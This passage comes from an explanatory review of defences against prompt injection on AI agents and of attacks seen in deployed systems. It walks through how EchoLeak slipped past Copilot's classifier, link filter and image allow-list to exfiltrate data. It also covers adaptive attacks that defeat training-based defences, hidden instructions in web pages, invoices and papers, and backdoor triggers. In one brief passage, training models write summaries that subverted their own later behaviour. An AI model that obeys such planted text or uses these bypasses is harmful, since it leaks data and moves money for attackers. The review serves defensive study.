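| Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* | AssetOpsBench, five models | 21.6 points fewer on average | Same models undefended |

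The security results are much more consistent. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed twice as many harmless tasks as CaMeL but let a few attacks through. The low completion rates have several causes. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planner might fix. The adapted code in the *SecureClaw* comparison may also have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

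Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. If an invoice refers to a credit note, an ordinary agent can look for it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. Stronger models write better programs. With Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered scores on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, by 13.4 points. Debenedetti and colleagues found that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

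### Where the separation breaks down

Two CaMeL agents that are each secure can be insecure together. If the invoice agent sends a summary to another agent, the second agent's planner treats it as its user's request, so text from a stranger's invoice arrives as a trusted instruction. In tests with five models, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every remaining success took this route. They then made the agents send untrusted values separately from instructions, so that the receiving planner never saw those values. No attack succeeded after that, and performance on AssetOpsBench fell by only another 3.2 points. They ran all these tests without policies, so the results concern attempts to change the agents' plans, not attempts to supply false data.

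The interpreter can also lose track of a label. A program might set "urgent" to yes if the invoice asks for fast payment and to no otherwise. Both values come from the planner and look trusted, but the invoice determined which one applies. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind, a weakness that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified. That paper sets out a mathematical model of agents in which untrusted data provably can't influence any value labelled trusted.

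Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "never pay before checking the purchase order". In a simulated security office, the added check caught all seven programs that broke rules about order, approval or unfinished work, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL was likely to miss, so the result shows what the check adds but doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails.

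Agents that control a computer through its screen are harder to defend, because they have to look at the screen to know what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write out the possible branches in advance, which takes 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. An attacker can't add a new branch, but misleading content on the screen can still make the agent take the wrong one. Some of these attacks succeeded even when a second model checked the screen.

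### Training and filtering the model

Other defences try to stop the model from obeying the attacker. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to give system and user messages priority over text from tools. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's instruction over answers that follow an injected one. Classifiers screen documents before the model reads them. Simpler methods mark the untrusted text (spotlighting) or repeat the user's request after it (sandwiching).

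Developers of these defences usually tested them on fixed collections of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, using plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority of the 12. Two later papers, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found smaller but still substantial increases in attack success rates. The second paper is the source of the last row in the table here.

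| Defence | Tested by | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and sandwiching | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, a classifier, with GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | 0% | 28.0% |
| Average of several defences on Qwen3-4B | *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* | 21.7% | 41.8% |

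The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The results depend heavily on the attacker's resources. PIGuard let through 71% of attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, where the attacker could see the classifier's confidence scores. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the attacker had few attempts and learned only which attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. The proof that a filter can fail when it is weaker than the model it protects uses a contrived model, but in these experiments attacks also got past filters protecting ordinary models.

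Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that participants in Gray Swan's competitions now find very few attacks that work on recent Gemini models. The researchers then gave teams of AI agents up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, with all defences outside the model switched off. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, a target running the same model resisted in 66 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one.

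The attackers tried to get the model to make a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. A model might refuse an obviously harmful action more often, so these figures may overstate the danger of theft. Resistance also depended on the attacking model. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash in every scenario but resisted another copy of itself in only 87%. A model that is secure today may therefore become less secure when attackers get better models. An allow-list doesn't have this weakness, because a more persuasive instruction can't add an account to the list.

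In this experiment, hiding the defender's reasoning helped the defender. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all scenarios when Gemini 3.8 Flash could not read its reasoning, and in 92% when Flash could.

### A direct comparison

Few studies test both kinds of defence on the same attacks, and most of the pairs of safeguard and attack that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued had not been tested. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) provides one comparison. Its agent had to summarise a web page while holding a secret token that it was allowed to send to only one trusted address. GPT-4o never leaked the token in response to ten kinds of plainly worded attack. When the page presented the same leak as a routine technical step, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of trials overall, and in every trial with two of the wordings. Rewording also raised the success rate substantially on four of the other five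 models.

They compared the main defences on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Leaks with reworded attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate channel for untrusted text | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Allow-list of destinations | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

Results on the same test could vary by about 13 points between runs, so the first three results don't show that SecAlign made things worse. They do show that it didn't solve the problem, although in a control test it blocked all 20 of the simple injections it was designed to stop. The two zeros are unsurprising, because the allow-list blocks every address except the trusted one, and in the other design the reader never had the token. That second design was also a simplified version of CaMeL, tested on agents that took a single step.

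Rahman and Kim also tried a check that searched outgoing messages for the token. It failed every time against one encoding that they hadn't designed it to recognise. By contrast, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a check on a model's replies prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Checks like these fail once attackers find a form of the secret that they miss, whereas an allow-list doesn't have to recognise the secret.

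The ChatGPT product resisted in all 48 valid trials. Rahman and Kim couldn't tell whether the model, a filter or the system prompt was responsible, because outsiders can't see how OpenAI combines them. A company that uses the same model through OpenAI's programming interface can't assume it gets the same protection.

### What a deployer can do without the weights

Most companies can't retrain the model they use, but they control the software that prepares its input. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, describes four steps for software that screens CVs:

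- It keeps only the text that a person would see on the page.
- It removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets.
- It deletes phrases that look like instructions to the screening system.
- It puts the remaining text between markers, and the system prompt tells the model to treat everything between them as data. The software first removes any copies of the markers from the CV, so that a candidate can't close the section early.

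Barach tested this on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained an attack. The first three steps together left 16.7% of the attacks working. The markers alone reduced this to 0%, but the "model" in the test was a simple program that Barach had written to ignore instructions between the markers. Real models don't do this reliably. Spotlighting relies on a similar idea, and Nasr and colleagues defeated it more than 95% of the time. The markers are easy to add and worth using, but Barach's test doesn't show how well they would work when a real model reads an invoice.

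The first two steps are more reliable, because they don't depend on how a model behaves. Barach's detector caught every attack that used a hiding technique, however it was worded. The four attacks it missed were all visible. Barach argues that this puts attackers in a difficult position, since a recruiter might notice a visible instruction. This helps the invoice agent less, because the clerk may never open the invoice. The software also doesn't yet handle PDFs, the format of the company's invoices.

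### Harm within the rules

Some attacks don't need the agent to break any rule. A recruiter's agent might have no tools and only rank candidates. If a hidden instruction makes it rank a weak candidate first, it has still acted within its permissions. A visible lie about ten years of experience could have the same effect, and Barach notes that separating instructions from data can't help against such a lie. CaMeL can stop an invoice from adding a payment to the plan, but it can't guarantee that a summary of the invoice is true. Tallam and Miller add that the summary could pass a hidden instruction on to the clerk, who might then carry it out.

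Vague requests make such harm harder to prevent. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said than when the user named the action. If a clerk writes "deal with the emails in this inbox", the software can't determine whether an unexpected payment is part of the job. CaMeL's planner would have trouble with this request too, because it can't write the program without seeing the emails. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between flexibility and security, which deployers are most likely to notice when requests are vague.

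CaMeL protects the planner from untrusted text, but it relies on the planner being trustworthy. Someone who poisoned the model's training could plant a backdoor whose trigger appears in the planner's normal input, such as the company's name in the system prompt. The trigger could then cause the planner to write a thief's account number directly into the program. A fixed list of approved accounts would stop the payment, but labels might not, because the system by Nikolaou and colleagues, for example, treats values that the planner writes as trusted.

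Deployers who worry about backdoors need at least some limits that don't rely on any model being trustworthy. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests its limits by assuming that the model will request whatever tool call the attacker wants and measuring whether the surrounding software stops it. Such a test doesn't require finding the backdoor's trigger, but it covers only the harmful actions that the testers thought of.

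### People who approve what they cannot check

A deployer can ask a person to decide cases that no rule covers, such as the first payment to a new supplier. This works badly when the agent asks too often. If a clerk reviews 200 invoices a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent, the clerk will see a fraudulent one about every 50 days. To keep people from approving requests unread, Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest letting the agent read low-risk data freely, asking for quick confirmation of minor changes that involve untrusted data, and requiring stronger approval for irreversible actions, such as bank transfers. They did not test this scheme on real users.

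Fewer requests help only if the clerk can check the ones that remain. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence, because a hijacked agent would also write the explanation. The deployer's software can show the requested account number next to the one on file, along with the document the new one came from. The clerk can then call the supplier on a phone number the company already had, which works even if the clerk knows nothing about how the agent reached its decision.

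### Official advice

David C gives similar advice in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warning that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He advises organisations to reduce both its likelihood and its impact. Designers should rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. For example, a model processing an email from an outsider shouldn't have access to privileged tools. Marking untrusted text and training models to ignore instructions in it can make attacks harder, but the centre advises against relying on these measures alone.

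The centre also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and watching for failed calls, which may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack. It says that if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

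## Hidden instructions found in deployed systems

To decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, a company needs to know how often attackers try these methods on real agents and how often they succeed. Laboratory success rates measure neither. Reports about products in use are more useful, but they mix three kinds of evidence that news coverage often doesn't distinguish. Researchers demonstrate a flaw in a product, usually on their own accounts. Security companies find malicious text in circulation, for example in an email or on a web page. Occasionally, someone shows that an attack harmed a victim.

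### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a flaw that researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how an outsider could steal data from it with a single email:

1. The attacker sends an employee a long email. The instructions in it are ordinary visible text, worded as requests to the recipient, and never mention AI. This got them past the classifier that Microsoft used to catch injected instructions.
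2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context window, and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information out.

Two other safeguards should have prevented this. Microsoft filtered outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from an allow-list of domains, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any other address on request, so it could pass data on to anyone.

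The attacker also had to make Copilot retrieve the email. The researchers couldn't tune the text to match Copilot's search because Microsoft doesn't publish which embedding method it uses, so they repeated the instructions under headings on common office topics, such as leave and staff onboarding. This crude approach worked.

Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. The attack could leak anything Copilot had loaded into its context window, including the earlier conversation. The email also included an instruction not to mention it as a source, so the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question.

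Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A copy of the advisory, exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and marks it as not exploited. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*. Microsoft was probably well placed to check, since the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but its customers have to rely on its statement.

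The researchers gave conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. According to the Q&A page, however, organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails.

EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, targeted a real product, but the only known attacks were the researchers' demonstrations. The same is true of the exploit in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, which shows a coding agent with over a million downloads following instructions in invisible characters. The download count indicates how many users the flaw might have exposed, not how many were attacked.

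### Instructions on web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Google first used a program to find phrases typical of prompt injections. It then used Gemini to assess whether the text was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. The later stages were necessary because most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

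Many of the remaining instructions had little to do with crime. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and some came from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include extra context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. Other sites tried to keep agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data. It also found several commands to delete the files on a user's computer, but thought these were unlikely to work.

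Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no total, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000.

Google concluded that attackers were experimenting but had not yet used recent research on a large scale. Its search method makes that conclusion more likely, because searching for well-known phrases finds mostly crude attacks. The EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI, would probably not have matched. Google acknowledges that it may have missed unusual wording, and the archive excludes most social media. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reported cases of instructions found on websites. The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of such instructions in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

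In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), the security company Zscaler describes finding a website that posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. The attacker had filled it with search terms so that coding agents looking for help would find it. Text outside the visible part of the page, and in metadata for search engines, presented a $3 licence as the solution to an error message. The site took payment by card or cryptocurrency and showed people the same payment options. The attacker had 10 GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites, with themes ranging from restaurant bookings to visa applications.

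Zscaler tested the site on an agent that had a web browser, a payment tool and no spending limit. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", although the test took place in a sandbox with no real money.

SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Victims could still have paid by card, since card payments would not appear in the wallet. A Zscaler researcher told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen a small sum to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

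Zscaler also found a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one. No model accepted the fake when it could compare it with the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

These findings changed as other people retold them. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns, but Zscaler's report doesn't show any. The monitor carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views, but anyone counting incidents from such entries could mistake a sandbox test for a theft.

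### Instructions in email

Much of the hidden text in malicious emails targets spam filters, not agents. Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security wrote in May 2026 that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes were still mostly proofs of concept. They described one scam that contained invisible text from an Adidas newsletter and another with a passage from a romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would judge the emails harmless. Sublime calls both prompt injections, but neither passage contains an instruction, so a count that includes them is a poor measure of how often attackers give AI systems instructions.

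Wescott told IT Brew of seeing a few dozen such cases in a single week, but added, "We did not see it work." Some emails do contain instructions. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden instructions for a language model to classify it as benign. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reported that almost all the prompt injections Sublime was seeing were attempts to fool security tools.

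Microsoft (2026) shows how a count can mislead. Its researchers searched customers' email for the invisible Unicode characters that can carry hidden instructions. The first version of the search matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After they excluded these, matches jumped from about 21,000 on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day and stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

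The researchers found no hidden instructions in the messages they sampled. The senders were advertising fraudulent business loans and had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise those words. About 96% of the flagged volume came from this campaign. Counting every match as a prompt injection would have meant reporting more than a million attacks a day.

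By October, security companies were describing emails aimed at both a person and an AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on one that the security company Barracuda analysed. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false "priority action", changing a supplier's payment details, to its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was.

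*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign most similar to an attack on the invoice agent, which Sublime observed on 22 October. The attackers posed as chief executives or co-founders of the companies they targeted and sent financial controllers invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity company. They invented earlier messages in the thread and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The emails also contained an instruction for AI agents to forward the message and its PDF to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. The attackers wrote this instruction in invisible characters, inside a block that mail programs don't display.

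The instruction did not require the agent to pay anyone or send anything outside the company, so a rule against emailing outsiders would not have stopped it. If an agent obeyed, the accounts department would receive the invoice from a colleague's mailbox, which might make it more convincing.

Sublime tried the email on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged the email as an attack and advised the user to report it. Trent reports no case of an agent forwarding the email or a company paying, and describes attacks on inbox agents as experimental.

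Criminals may soon find such campaigns easier to run. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Offering a tool for sale is evidence that sellers expect demand, but not that anyone has used it successfully.

Zscaler, Barracuda and Sublime all sell protection against these attacks and choose which cases to publish. For example, Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* invites readers to see the company's product in action and features its report on the October invoices. These companies can also report only what their own systems detect. Bertiger and Wescott's remark that dramatic injections make up less than 1% of what they see is more credible because it doesn't help sell protection, although they don't say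 what total they are measuring against.

### Instructions in scientific papers

Some researchers have hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their own papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 such preprints, with lead authors from 14 institutions. The preprints contained instructions in white or tiny text for AI systems to give a positive review. One of the researchers involved defended this as a way to counter reviewers who used AI when they weren't supposed to. Nikkei did not show that any of the instructions had got a paper accepted. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, mentions a similar case of white-on-white text in a US court filing.

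ICML, a large machine-learning conference, provided better evidence that such instructions work when its organisers used them to enforce their rules in 2026. They hid text in the PDFs they sent to reviewers, telling any language model that read a paper to include certain phrases in its review. In March they announced that they had caught 506 reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to, and they rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers.

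In hundreds of cases, a commercial model followed an instruction hidden in a document, and the person using it submitted the result without noticing. The instruction was harmless and looked like part of the job, like the sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz. The organisers couldn't calculate a success rate, because they didn't know how many reviewers had used AI without the phrases appearing.

### Malicious skills

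Some skills in public registries deliver conventional malware. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and classified 341 (about 12%) as malicious. Most belonged to one campaign, in which the skills' instructions falsely presented a program that stole passwords and other private data as a required download.

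The text was readable, and it could deceive a person who followed the steps as easily as it could deceive an agent. Attackers did not need hidden comments like the ones Wang and colleagues tested. The count is much better evidence of attempts than of harm, because a listed skill may have few real users.

### Attacks that caused harm

Reports of losses are rare. FinBox Research, a company newsletter, describes an attacker who disguised a transfer command in a coding prompt. xAI's Grok followed it, and a connected bot sent $204,000 in cryptocurrency tokens to an outside wallet. FinBox calls this the first major prompt injection against an agent with authority over money. If the attacker gave Grok the prompt directly, it was a direct injection. A limit on transfers or a list of approved wallets would have prevented the loss without anyone needing to see inside Grok.

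A clearer case of harm from indirect injection involved Cline, a coding agent. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue could cause the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports to run commands, which could expose the credentials for publishing new versions. An attacker apparently used this weakness. The issue title was in plain view, but the agent acted on it before any person did. Days later someone published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it.

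Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) mentions only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. The true number is probably higher, because victims are confirmed only if they notice the loss, trace it to an agent and disclose it. A hijacked agent's reply may show no sign of the attack, as Gray Swan's competition showed.

An investigator who finds a strange instruction in an agent's notes can't assume that an attacker wrote it. Willison cites an OpenAI report on models in training that inserted such instructions themselves. When an agent fills its context window, it summarises its work and continues from the summary. Some models wrote summaries that subverted their own later behaviour.

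### Backdoors in released models

No public report appears to have confirmed a deliberately planted, malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. The known cases all fall short in some way:

- In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the moon, and uploaded it under a name resembling that of the original developer. This was a demonstration.
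- In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The danger was ordinary program code in the files, which ran when someone loaded the model. The models had not learned the behaviour.
- The developers of Gaperon planted harmless triggers in their own model and said so.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. In one test, a reference to Tibet raised the rate from 19% to 27%. This resembles a trigger, but CrowdStrike thought it was more likely to be an accidental result of training than a deliberate backdoor. Outsiders would need the training records to establish whether anyone intended it.

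The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there are no backdoors. Suppose ten popular models each contained one, and each backdoor had a 2% chance of being discovered within a year. The chance of a year without discoveries would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If each backdoor had a 50% chance of being discovered, that figure would fall to about 0.1%, and a year without discoveries would be strong evidence that there were no backdoors.

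Nobody knows how likely a backdoor is to be found, but experience with planted ones suggests that the chance is low if the backdoor is well made. If independent groups ran Microsoft's scanner on every major open model and published the results, finding no backdoors would be stronger evidence that few exist. Another reason to expect few is that emailing hidden instructions to an agent costs a criminal far less than corrupting a model.

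### Comparison with the laboratory

Attackers in the field use much simpler methods than researchers do. These campaigns relied on text that browsers and mail programs don't display, or on sentences that sound like routine office requests. None of them used finely tuned pixels or poisoned pretraining data. EchoLeak was more elaborate, but mostly in how it got data past link filters and browser restrictions. Criminals may use simple methods because these are enough, or because they lack the skill for others. They may also use sophisticated methods that nobody has detected.

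Reports of hidden instructions in deployed systems also include almost no success rates. Zscaler's figure of 4 models out of 26 comes from its own sandbox, and Google counted pages without knowing which agents had read them. Even a very low success rate could be profitable when the sums are large, since one payment of an $88,000 invoice would be worth more than 29,000 payments of $3. This may be one reason criminals add hidden instructions to invoice fraud, which already works on people. The extra text costs almost nothing, and the email can still fool a person if every agent ignores the instructions.

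In most of these cases, the attackers hid instructions only from people looking at a screen. Software that reads the raw text can find such instructions, which is why they make up most of the recorded cases. A false note like the one the invoice agent saved in March would be much harder to spot, and the company would probably report the loss as ordinary fraud.
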